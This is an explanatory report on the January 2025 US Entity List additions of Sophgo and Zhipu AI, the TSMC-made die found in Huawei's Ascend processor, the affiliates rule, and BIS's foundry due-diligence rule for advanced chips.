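# The January 2025 US Entity List Additions of Zhipu AI and Sophgo, and the Foundry Due-Diligence Rule

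## The Entity List and the two listing rules of 16 January 2025

On 15 January 2025, in the final days of the Biden administration, the US Department of Commerce announced three rules meant to limit China's access to advanced chips and artificial intelligence. Two of them took effect the next day and added 27 companies to the Entity List, the department's list of foreign parties that cannot receive items under US export jurisdiction without a licence. Most of the 27 belonged to two Chinese groups. One was Sophgo, a chip designer. A die (a single piece of silicon) that Sophgo ordered from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, had matched one in an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei. The other group was Zhipu AI, a developer of large language models that now trades as Z.ai. The third rule requires foundries, the factories that make chips designed by others, to presume that an advanced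 chip falls under US restrictions until someone shows otherwise.

### How the list works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls within the Commerce Department. It keeps the Entity List as a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use items. The list dates from February 1997 and at first concerned nuclear proliferation, according to BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). BIS has since widened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

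To list a party, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has been involved in such activity, is involved now, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is fairly easy to meet, since a risk of future conduct is enough. The facts must be specific, but BIS published none in either January rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the rule on Sophgo, gives a few sentences of reasons for sixteen companies together and no evidence.

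The End-User Review Committee decides which companies and organizations are on the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, and State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury also have seats. It adds an entry by majority vote but removes or modifies one only by unanimous vote, so any one department can keep a company on the list indefinitely. In the second January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed three Indian nuclear and rare-earth bodies to support energy cooperation with India. In the BIS press release for that rule, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, presented the additions and removals together as a way to "shape behavior".

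The licence requirement for all 27 companies covers every item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, and binds sellers in third countries as well as American ones. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless the applicant gives a strong reason to grant a licence. The requirement is not quite a ban, since, as the agency pointed out in a press release, "exporters can always apply for a license" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

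BIS gives no warning of a listing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual duty of US agencies to publish a proposal, invite comment and delay the effective date, and BIS invoked a second exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. The only relief in January 2025 was for goods already aboard a carrier on 16 January, which could proceed on the old terms if the exporter completed the shipment by 18 February.

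### The two rules and BIS's reasons

BIS split the 27 names between two rules, which differ in their reasons and legal force. The citations in the table give the volume and page of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

| | First rule (90 FR 4621) | Second rule (90 FR 4617) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies added | 16 | 11 |
| Location | China 14, Singapore 2 | China 11 |
| Main names | Sophgo and related companies | Zhipu and related companies (10), RSLaser (1) |
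| Licence requirement | All items subject to the EAR | All items subject to the EAR |
| Review policy | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Footnote 4 | Yes | No |

BIS said that the sixteen companies in the first rule support or contribute to the development of advanced computing chips, and that these chips further China's advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance. It also said that the companies supply Chinese public security users and "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei", which had been on the list since 2019. The rule does not mention TSMC or the die in Huawei's processor, and it describes diversion to Huawei only as a risk.

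BIS justified listing the ten AI companies in a single sentence of the second rule (Federal Register, 2025), stating that they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It named no military customer, product or project. The same reason might apply to many other Chinese AI laboratories, and it is hard to tell from the rule why BIS chose Zhipu over them.

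The eleventh company, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics (also known as RSLaser), was helping to develop lithography technology, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, for advanced chip factories in China. BIS was concerned that China could then make advanced chips for military use at home. BIS's reasoning is more specific here, since it identified both an activity and the result it feared.

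### What footnote 4 adds

Footnote 4 is a mark in the licence column of an entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced it in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) for 28 Chinese entities already on the list. A year later, BIS added 13 AI developers and restricted foundries worldwide from sending chips to listed parties, according to a summary on Mondaq.

An ordinary entry covers only items that are already subject to the EAR, and a chip from a factory in Taiwan is not automatically one of them. A foreign direct product rule brings such goods under US jurisdiction on account of the American technology, software or equipment behind them. The version for footnote 4, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, has two conditions, and both must hold:

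- *The product.* Either the item is the direct product of technology or software in any of 18 control categories for electronics, computing, telecommunications and information security, or it comes from a plant that depends on equipment which is itself the product of such American technology or software. Testing equipment counts.
- *The customer.* The seller has "knowledge" that a footnote 4 company is a party to the transaction, for instance as purchaser, consignee or end user, or that the item will go into (or help to make or develop) any part, component or equipment that such a company produces, buys or orders.

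Chip factories around the world rely on American tools, so the product condition is easy to meet.

BIS already had a country-wide rule for advanced chips going to China, but footnote 4 covers more goods. Nearly the same technology and equipment trigger both rules. According to a table in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), the foreign product can be "any item" under footnote 4, while under the country-wide rule it has to belong to certain control categories, chiefly 3A090, which covers powerful AI chips, and the related categories for computers that contain them.

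Suppose Sophgo orders two chips from a foundry in Taiwan. One is an AI processor powerful enough for category 3A090. The foundry needs a licence for it with or without footnote 4, even if it delivers the chip to Sophgo's Singapore company, because the country-wide rule covers buyers anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The other chip, perhaps for a security camera, falls below every threshold in that rule. The foundry could normally ship it without a licence, but footnote 4 requires one, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. The footnote therefore mainly affects Sophgo's orders for ordinary chips from foreign factories.

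Zhipu, by contrast, needs computing power, and the country-wide rule already required a licence for the best foreign-made AI chips before BIS listed the company. The listing extended the requirement to everything else subject to the EAR, such as an American server with chips below the thresholds. Zhipu can still buy a comparable foreign-made server if no other US rule covers it, because Zhipu's entries lack the footnote. The country-wide controls have since expanded. In November 2026 BIS imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This requirement applies whether or not those companies are listed.

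### How many companies, and how many groups

The two rules added 27 entities, 16 in the first and 11 in the second. The figure of "25 Chinese entities" counts only those located in China. It leaves out two Singapore companies in the first rule, PowerAir Pte. and Sophgo Technologies Pte., although the latter's name suggests it is part of the Sophgo group.

Names and addresses suggest, but do not prove, that the 25 entries represent Sophgo, Zhipu, RSLaser and perhaps three other companies whose connections are unclear. Of the 14 entries in China under the first rule, 12 have names that include Sophgo or Sophon or begin with "Suan" (Sophgo's Chinese name is Suanneng). The other two are Quliang Electronics and Tianjin Shunhua Technology. Seven of the ten AI companies have Zhipu in their names. Two others, Beijing Lingxin and Beijing Yuanyin, have addresses in Zhipu's building, and Yuanyin shares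 Room 801 with Beijing Zhipu Future. The entry for the tenth, Nanjing Zhihu Information Technology, shows no such tie. A Reuters report carried by Malay Mail said that "most" of the nine companies listed alongside Zhipu AI were Zhipu entities.

In the first rule's explanatory text, the committee approves the addition of Chengdu Suanfeng Technology, but the entry on the list names the company as Chengdu Suanze Technology.

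The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), a separate rule published on 6 January, added another 13 entities: 11 in China, one in Burma and one in Pakistan. Together, the three rules made 40 additions in January, 36 of them in China. A count of 25 Chinese listings may also be correct if it covers only the two rules of 16 January.

The number of listings is a poor measure of how strict US policy is, because it gives a regional subsidiary the same weight as Zhipu's parent company, and an entry with footnote 4 the same weight as one without it. One rule in December 2024 added 140 entities, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The 27 additions of mid-January look minor next to that only if every listing counts equally.

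The published totals also exclude decisions that the government chose not to carry out. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency committee had in 2025 approved the listing of the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The Trump administration held the listings back to avoid friction with Beijing. The committee had thus approved listing roughly four times as many companies as BIS listed on 16 January. A majority vote therefore does not guarantee a listing, whatever the formal procedure.

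Counting by country can also mislead, because a tally of Chinese companies leaves out firms listed elsewhere over the suspected diversion of chips to China. In November 2026 BIS listed three companies in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand during an investigation into the suspected diversion of Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026). The best known is Megaspeed, and *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) describes the other six as related firms.

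### Subsidiaries that BIS has not named

Both January rules contain long runs of similar names because BIS must list a subsidiary separately to cover it if the subsidiary is a separate legal person. Under what BIS calls the "legally distinct" standard, an entry covers only the named company and its branches in the same country, including branches with different names. An entry for Zhipu's head company alone would not have covered its companies in Hangzhou or Shenzhen, and any new company that Zhipu founded after January 2025 was not on the list when it was founded. A seller to an unlisted subsidiary still needs a licence if the listed parent is itself a party to the sale, for example as the end user.

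BIS came to think the standard invited evasion, because a listed company could set up new companies and BIS had to keep publishing rules to catch up. On 30 September 2025 it published the affiliates rule to fix this, modeled on the Treasury's sanctions practice. Any foreign company owned 50 percent or more by listed parties, directly or indirectly, now comes under the Entity List automatically. The stakes of different listed owners are added together, and the strictest terms that apply to any of them apply to the company. In BIS's example, listed company A owns 35 percent of company C, and listed company B, which is under less strict terms, owns 15 percent. C reaches the threshold and becomes subject to A's terms, as does company D, which is half owned by C. Footnotes pass down in the same way. If Zhipu held 35 percent of a foreign firm and Sophgo held 15 percent, footnote 4 would apply to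 that firm because of Sophgo's stake, even though it is the smaller one.

Exporters are responsible for identifying affiliates. Checking a name against the official screening list would no longer be enough, because the list would not show them. An exporter who knows that a listed party holds a stake but not how large it is must find out, use an applicable exception or apply for a licence. Liability is strict, so an honest mistake is no defence. For holdings clearly below 50 percent, BIS asked only for extra checks.

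The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 and set it to return automatically on 10 November 2026. The suspension followed trade talks between the United States and China, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025). The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked to the truce between the two countries. China also extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 US entities by two months, under the consensus reached in the eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

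As of early December 2026, the old standard applies, so the Entity List does not cover a legally separate subsidiary of Sophgo or Zhipu unless BIS has named it. The country-wide chip rule still covers such a subsidiary for the advanced chips within its scope, because that rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. If BIS lets the suspension lapse in January, the number of companies under Entity List restrictions would rise sharply, even with no new entries.

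## Sophgo and the TSMC-made die in Huawei's AI processor

Sophgo specialises in AI chips for particular tasks such as video analysis and increasingly uses RISC-V, an open instruction set, for its general-purpose processors, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. The company began in 2020 as a spin-off from Bitmain, a Chinese maker of bitcoin-mining chips and machines, Clarke reported in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. Micree Zhan co-founded both companies.

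Bitmain and Sophgo remained close. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't set to ban Huawei intermediary Sophgo over AI chip supplies* reports that Zhan indirectly holds 23 percent of Sophgo and that Sophgo wrote to the US Federal Communications Commission from a Bitmain email address in 2023. It also repeats a Reuters report that the two companies had supplied AI processors to Chinese state-owned firms, universities and police departments. BIS may have been referring to the police sales when it wrote that the sixteen companies supply public security users.

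TSMC made the original Ascend 910, Huawei's AI processor, until US restrictions stopped it in 2020. Since September of that year, Huawei has needed a US licence to buy chips made with American technology, which nearly all chips are, so it could not lawfully order advanced chips directly from TSMC. Sophgo was not on the Entity List in 2024. TSMC could therefore take its orders, except for certain advanced chips that already required a licence for any Chinese customer, as Neowin's *Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC faces $1 billion fine after inadvertently supplying Huawei* explains.

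### From the teardown to the listing

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, a later version of the processor, and found silicon from TSMC. TSMC investigated, and that month it told US and Taiwanese authorities that a chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted company. It stopped shipments to a client at about the same time, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

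The news site The Information reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made smartphone or AI chips for Huawei. TSMC responded on 18 October that it had a "robust and comprehensive export system" for ensuring compliance (Taipei Times, 2024). Reuters then identified the TSMC client involved as Xiamen Sophgo, whose chip matched the one in Huawei's 910B.

Sophgo denied "any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei". It said it had always complied with US export controls and had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it was not involved, according to the statement quoted by TechPowerUp. NetEase reported that Sophgo also reserved the right to sue those who spread false reports, including media outlets and a "hostile competitor".

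In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below. TSMC had already cut off one client, but the order covered Chinese customers in general, which made it harder for Huawei to use a different front company. BIS listed Sophgo two months later. South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025) linked the January rules to these earlier curbs on TSMC.

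### What the evidence supports

TechInsights attributed the 910B's main die, which holds its AI computing units, to N7HPC, a variant of TSMC's 7-nanometre process for high clock speeds. The packaging, which joins the die to its memory on a silicon base, closely resembled TSMC's CoWoS-S method, but the analysts suspected it was a Chinese copy. TSMC therefore probably made the die but not the finished processor. TechInsights (2025) later confirmed that it had completed its package and die analysis of the 910B in 2024.

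The link to Sophgo comes from anonymous sources, because a teardown cannot show who ordered a die. In April 2025, two such sources told Reuters that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B and that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for the company, according to The Japan Times (2025). TSMC's account partly supports this. The company acknowledged that one type of chip made for a customer might have been diverted, but it named neither the customer nor the restricted company.

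BIS wrote only of a risk of diversion, but many news reports claimed more. The South China Morning Post described Sophgo's chip as "illegally incorporated" into Huawei's processor. Tom's Hardware called Sophgo an intermediary and stated as fact that it had ordered Huawei-designed dies from TSMC.

If the match is correct, Sophgo's denial is hard to accept in full. The computing core of an Ascend processor is unlikely to be a general product that Huawei happened to find on the market, so Huawei's design would somehow have had to reach TSMC through Sophgo's order. In *Bitmain’s AI chips are real—and radioactive*, Peddie gives the manufacturing process for some Sophgo products. TSMC made those at 12 or 28 nanometres, and the die was more advanced. A third party could still have used Sophgo's account or misled the company about the buyer. The public evidence does not establish how much Sophgo's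 managers knew.

The timing of Sophgo's orders is also unclear. Tom's Hardware dated Sophgo's order to 2024, but heise online reported that Chinese cloud companies such as Baidu had been unofficially receiving the 910B since 2022. Either Sophgo's orders began earlier, or the first processors used dies from another source.

### The sixteen listed companies

BIS did not describe what each of the sixteen companies does, so the roles below are inferred from the names, aliases and addresses on the list and from news reports.

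| Probable role | Companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Main company | Sophgo Technologies Ltd. (Beijing) | Its aliases include "Sophgo" and "SOPHON" |
| TSMC's customer | Xiamen Sophgo Technologies | Press reports on the halted shipments |
| Other companies under the Sophgo or Sophon name | Sophon Technology (Beijing), Fujian Sophon, Qingdao Sophgo, Wuhan Suanneng, Wuxi Suanneng | Names and aliases |
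| Probable affiliates | Chengdu Suanze, Fujian Suanxin, Jiangsu Suanxin, Shanghai Suanhu, Suanli (Fujian) | Names beginning with "Suan", like Sophgo's Chinese name |
| Singapore company | Sophgo Technologies Pte. | Name |
| Unclear | Quliang Electronics, Tianjin Shunhua Technology, PowerAir Pte. | No name in common with Sophgo |

Xiamen Sophgo matters most to the Huawei case because it was the company to which TSMC suspended shipments. Suanli (Fujian) may run or supply data centres, judging only from its name, which means "computing power", and its address in a big-data industrial park in Fuzhou.

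Quliang Electronics is at an integrated-circuit science park in Jinjiang, Fujian province. The location suggests a semiconductor business, possibly a supplier or contractor, but does not show who owns it. PowerAir has an office at 1 Raffles Place in Singapore, a different address from that of Sophgo's Singapore company. BIS may have listed either company for its role in the same supply chain rather than for being owned by Sophgo.

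The list may also have gaps. Sophgo said it had more than ten research sites in China, including one in Shenzhen, and operations in the United States. None of the sixteen entries has a Shenzhen address. The listing would cover a branch there but not, for now, a separate subsidiary.

### How many dies Huawei obtained

The most detailed estimate comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, where Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei received more than 2.9 million TSMC-made Ascend dies. They cite their own earlier work for the figure and do not show the calculation. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, similarly said that TSMC had made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and had probably ended up with Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).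 The two estimates may draw on the same information, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. PhoneArena's *Huawei’s chip workaround could cost Apple’s chipmaker over $1 billion* repeats Heim's figure alongside a lower one of more than 2 million.

The 910B uses one compute die, and the newer 910C uses two. A stock of 2.9 million dies could therefore yield at most 2.9 million 910Bs or 1.45 million 910Cs. With 2 million dies, the limits would be 2 million 910Bs or 1 million 910Cs. Real output would be lower, because some dies have defects and some packages fail.

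Patel and colleagues also estimated how many processors Huawei shipped, and the table converts their estimates into dies. For 2024, they say only that most units were 910Bs, so the table includes a range based on 910Cs making up anywhere from none to almost half of the units. For 2025, all units other than 910Cs are counted as 910Bs.

| Year | Ascend processors shipped | Dies needed |
|---|---|---|
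| 2024 | 507,000, mostly 910B | 0.51 to 0.76 million |
| 2025 (forecast) | 805,000, including 653,000 910C | 1.46 million |
| Both years | 1,312,000 | 1.97 to 2.22 million |

A stock of 2.9 million TSMC-made dies would have left Huawei with roughly 700,000 to 900,000 at the end of 2025, even if it had used no other dies. It also used some from SMIC, China's leading foundry. The lower estimate of the stock, 2 million, would have covered most or all of the two years' shipments.

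### Whether the listing came too late

The listing came too late to keep these dies from Huawei. TSMC had stopped deliveries in October 2024, about three months before BIS acted, and a listing cannot recall goods that a buyer already holds. Huawei needed about 1.5 million dies for its forecast 2025 shipments. It entered the year with 2.1 to 2.4 million on the larger estimate and 1.2 to 1.5 million on the smaller one. The smaller stock would have left at most a modest gap for SMIC to fill.

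The TSMC-made dies gave Huawei time while SMIC's yields at 7 nanometres were poor. Patel and colleagues judged that Ascend production would have been "much lower" without the TSMC stock, and expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025 that dies would no longer limit production. Listing Sophgo before TSMC had delivered most of the dies could have hurt Huawei considerably until then, but officials would have had to know about the diversion at the time.

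By 2025 the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, limited Huawei's output of AI processors more than the supply of dies did. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had acquired 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. South Korea's Samsung shipped 7 million of them between 2 December 2024, when the US announced controls on HBM, and 31 December, the deadline for full compliance. Patel and colleagues expected China's own memory maker, CXMT, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

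The listing could still prevent future orders through Sophgo, but it does not stop orders through front companies that BIS has not identified. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei continued to use such companies to have TSMC make network switches and data-centre processors, partly on its more advanced 5-nanometre process. The evidence for this is thinner than for the die in the 910B. If they are right, Huawei could reserve more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips.

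In September 2025, the TSMC stock was forecast to run out within nine months, or by about June 2026. Huawei has probably used most or all of it by now and depends on Chinese foundries for new Ascend dies. This conclusion rests on that forecast, and the actual size of the stock is not public.

### TSMC's legal exposure

In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing two anonymous people, that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. They said the regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. Taiwan's economy minister, J.W. Kuo, said that his ministry had no information about a fine and that TSMC obeyed the law wherever it operated, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Cao (2025) noted in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was unclear how or when the case would end.

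A maximum fine of $1 billion implies sales of about $500 million. That is roughly $170 per die if there were 2.9 million dies, or $250 if there were 2 million. If the reported sum was negotiated below the maximum, the sales were larger.

Two later cases show how much discretion BIS has. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegal shipments to SMIC worth about $126 million. This was the statutory maximum, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), and the second-highest penalty in the agency's history, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). Four months later the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending foreign-made goods worth about $72 million to Huawei or its affiliates, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert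 Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments and Bosch about half. At the same ratios, TSMC's penalty on sales of $500 million would be between $250 million and $1 billion. Penalties are generally rising, and bills before Congress could raise them further, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

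As of early December 2026, neither the Commerce Department nor TSMC appears to have announced a settlement. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC (2026) said that it had been cooperating with requests for information since October 2024 and could give "no assurance" that the authorities would find its business compliant. It had written much the same in its 2024 annual report. In the later report, TSMC added that export controls often depend on features of a chip that a foundry may be unable to verify. TSMC seems to be outlining a defence. BIS tried to solve the same verification problem with its new duties for foundries.

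### Sophgo after the listing

Sophgo seems to have stayed in business after the listing. Tom's Hardware had predicted beforehand that being listed would end the company, since it could no longer order from TSMC or buy chips outside China. American Affairs still counted Sophgo among China's leading chip companies after the listing. Peddie, who wrongly dates the listing to December 2024, reported that Chinese distributors and equipment makers were still selling two of its AI chips, the BM1684X and the BM1688. Other companies build the BM1684X into small AI computers.

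These sales are weak evidence of Sophgo's long-term prospects, because they may come from chips that TSMC made before October 2024. According to Peddie, Sophgo cannot start new wafers at TSMC and its future production is uncertain. Footnote 4 also bars foreign foundries from making its simpler products without a BIS licence. Sophgo could turn to a Chinese foundry, but it would probably have to redesign its chips for the new process and compete with Huawei for the most advanced capacity. In November 2026, TSMC also reportedly paused shipments to other Chinese designers after new US rules (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

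BIS did not include Bitmain in the January rule, and J.P. Morgan still ranked it among TSMC's top Chinese clients in June 2025, according to Peddie. Even if the affiliates rule came back into force, Sophgo's listing would not extend to Bitmain, because the rule does not cover a listed company's founders or their other businesses.

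## The foundry due-diligence rule

Before January 2025, a foundry needed a licence to make a powerful AI chip for a Chinese company, but it mostly had to take the customer's word for how powerful the chip was. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the third of the January rules, requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless a party that BIS trusts vouches for it. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January.

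### What foundries could not check

A customer who wants a restricted chip has a motive to understate its performance. BIS found that foundries often had no good way to detect this. Contracts could forbid them to analyse a customer's design file, and performance is hard to work out even from the file. Many foundries also never see the finished product, so a customer could order a die within the limits and then pay an OSAT company, a contractor that packages and tests chips, to build it into a product that exceeds them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* also describes "substantial challenges" for foundries in detecting false claims about performance.

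In October 2023, BIS had introduced Red Flag 19 to help foundries, telling them to investigate any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the restricted performance, and Red Flag 19 gave no guidance on those. It also did not suit foundries that ship bare dies, because someone else adds the memory later.

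BIS wanted the new rule to depend on facts that a customer cannot easily misstate, so it chose the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the transistor count of the finished package, which the foundry and the packaging company can establish together.

### The presumption

The restricted category, 3A090.a, depends on two measures. Total processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800. Performance density is that score divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres. A chip is in the category if it scores at least 4,800, or scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92.

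The foundry must start by presuming that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors (those that rise above the silicon surface), belongs in 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centres. The presumption about data centres matters because a chip that scores below 4,800 is exempt if it is not designed or marketed for them. Without that presumption, a customer could get the exemption simply by saying that the chip was for cars or games consoles.

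The presumption covers ordinary phone and PC processors as well as AI chips, and BIS acknowledged that it could catch a "substantial number of low-risk transactions". The presumption applies only to foundries and OSAT companies, so a distributor that resells the same chip classifies it in the usual way. If a foundry cannot overcome the presumption, it must meet every licence requirement for 3A090.a, even if the chip's actual performance is far lower.

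### Three ways to overcome it

The table lists the routes in the original rule. BIS narrowed two of them in November 2026. Country Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

| Route | Condition | Who vouches, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the criteria for "authorised" status | The designer states that the chip's performance is below 3A090.a |
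| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry packages the die outside Macau and Group D:5 | The foundry states that the package is below the transistor limit |
| Packaging by an OSAT company | The company is on BIS's approved list | The OSAT company states that the package is below the transistor limit |

A package with fewer than 30 billion transistors passes with or without HBM. For packages without HBM, BIS set higher limits for later years, probably because ordinary chips gain transistors with each generation. The last column below shows the largest total die area that would pass at a density of 90 million transistors per square millimetre.

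| Year of export | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM | Largest area without HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion | 333 mm² |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion | 389 mm² |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No higher limit stated | 333 mm², read literally |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion | 444 mm² |

The gap in 2028 comes from the regulatory text, which sets the limit at 35 billion for exports completed "in 2027" and 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter". Read literally, the text returns the limit to 30 billion in 2028. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last through that year.

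To estimate the count, the foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. It then adds up the dies in the package, leaving out memory and any logic dies made with older processes. Suppose, hypothetically, that a customer orders a die of 300 mm² at 90 million transistors per mm²:

- One die has 300 × 90 million = 27 billion transistors. It passes if the foundry or an approved OSAT company packages it alone.
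- Two dies in one package have 54 billion and fail under every limit in the table.

The two-die package might still be an ordinary product even though it fails the transistor count. The foundry must either get a statement from a trusted designer or treat the package as 3A090.a.

This method tends to overstate the count, since few designs are as dense throughout as the process allows. In close cases, BIS lets the foundry count the transistors from the chip's layout file with standard design software. If the customer's contract bars such analysis, the customer would presumably have to consent first.

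A chip under the transistor limit can also be restricted, at least if it is small, though BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit would be an advanced AI chip. If the 300 mm² die performed 222 trillion 8-bit operations per second, it would score 1,776 and have a performance density of exactly 5.92. A data-centre chip with those figures belongs in 3A090.a, even with only 27 billion transistors. A foundry that knew the real performance would still need any licence that 3A090.a requires, because being under the limit removes only the presumption.

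### Approved and authorised designers

BIS began with 33 approved designers and 24 approved OSAT companies. Most of the designers are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla. The others include MediaTek, Infineon and Sony. The OSAT list includes foundries that also package chips, such as TSMC and Samsung. The End-User Review Committee, which also decides on Entity List entries, chose the companies on both lists.

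A company that wants to join must describe its ownership, its products and any ties to governments or armed forces. It must also agree to inspections by US officials. The committee considers the company's record on export controls, its ability to prevent diversion and the controls in its home country. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Group D:5 cannot join, because BIS thinks they could face pressure to give foundries false information. A refusal does not create a new licence requirement.

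Authorised status is much easier to get because BIS does not vet the designer first. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of US allies and members of international export control arrangements. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or a D:5 country, and the designer must agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. It can then vouch for its own chips, much as customers did under the old system.

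In return, the foundry has to vet the designer and report on it every quarter. The vetting form has 21 yes-or-no questions. Some are basic, such as whether the company lacks a website or uses a phone number from another country. Others are meant to reveal hidden connections, such as whether its senior managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a company on a US screening list, or whether it has a parent or subsidiary in a D:5 country. The foundry must also ask whether the order is too large for a company of that size and whether the customer is overpaying. Any "yes" the foundry cannot explain is a red flag that it must investigate before going ahead.

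The quarterly report includes the completed form, the products concerned and the quantities sold. It covers chips that fall under 3A090.a and chips that the foundry must presume fall under it. The first report was due by 31 May 2025. Foundries do not have to report on approved designers.

### Costs and objections

BIS presented the rule partly as a response to companies that had asked for clearer instructions. It argued that designers in Taiwan and the eligible countries bring in the "vast majority" of foundries' revenue, so most business could continue without a licence. It placed the reporting duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, while far more companies design and package them.

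BIS expected 375 extra licence applications a year. It also expected 1,704 other submissions under the rule's new procedures, which it estimated would add 385 hours of work in total. That is about 14 minutes each, which looks too low if many of them involve checking a customer's ownership and staff.

The rule is harder on small designers than on large ones. Nvidia, for example, was on the approved list from the first day, while a start-up outside the eligible countries had to apply or arrange packaging that BIS would accept. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported that small and medium-sized designers without approved status had been the main users of the packaging routes. It also described concern in South Korea that closing those routes to some customers would hurt Samsung's foundry business and the country's packaging companies. Six of the 24 approved OSAT companies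 are Korean.

*Senators Urge Tightening of Rules on Chip Contract Manufacturers* (2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim called in June 2026 for stricter rules for companies such as TSMC, and that experts worried that measures against front companies were inadequate. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House also called on the government to enforce the rule.

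### The correction and the postponed deadline

BIS wrote the rule in a hurry, and the published text contained errors. The entry for 3A090 applied the worldwide licence requirement to the whole category "except 3A090.a", which left out the chips the rule was about. BIS issued a correction to this licence requirement in February 2025. Another passage in the original text required foundries to presume that a chip was restricted if its package was *below* the transistor limits, which contradicts both the rest of the rule and BIS's explanation of it.

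BIS meant authorised status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have it only if it had applied for approved status, and only for 180 days after filing the application. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) and a client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff both read the rule this way. A designer would therefore eventually need BIS's approval to vouch for its own chips.

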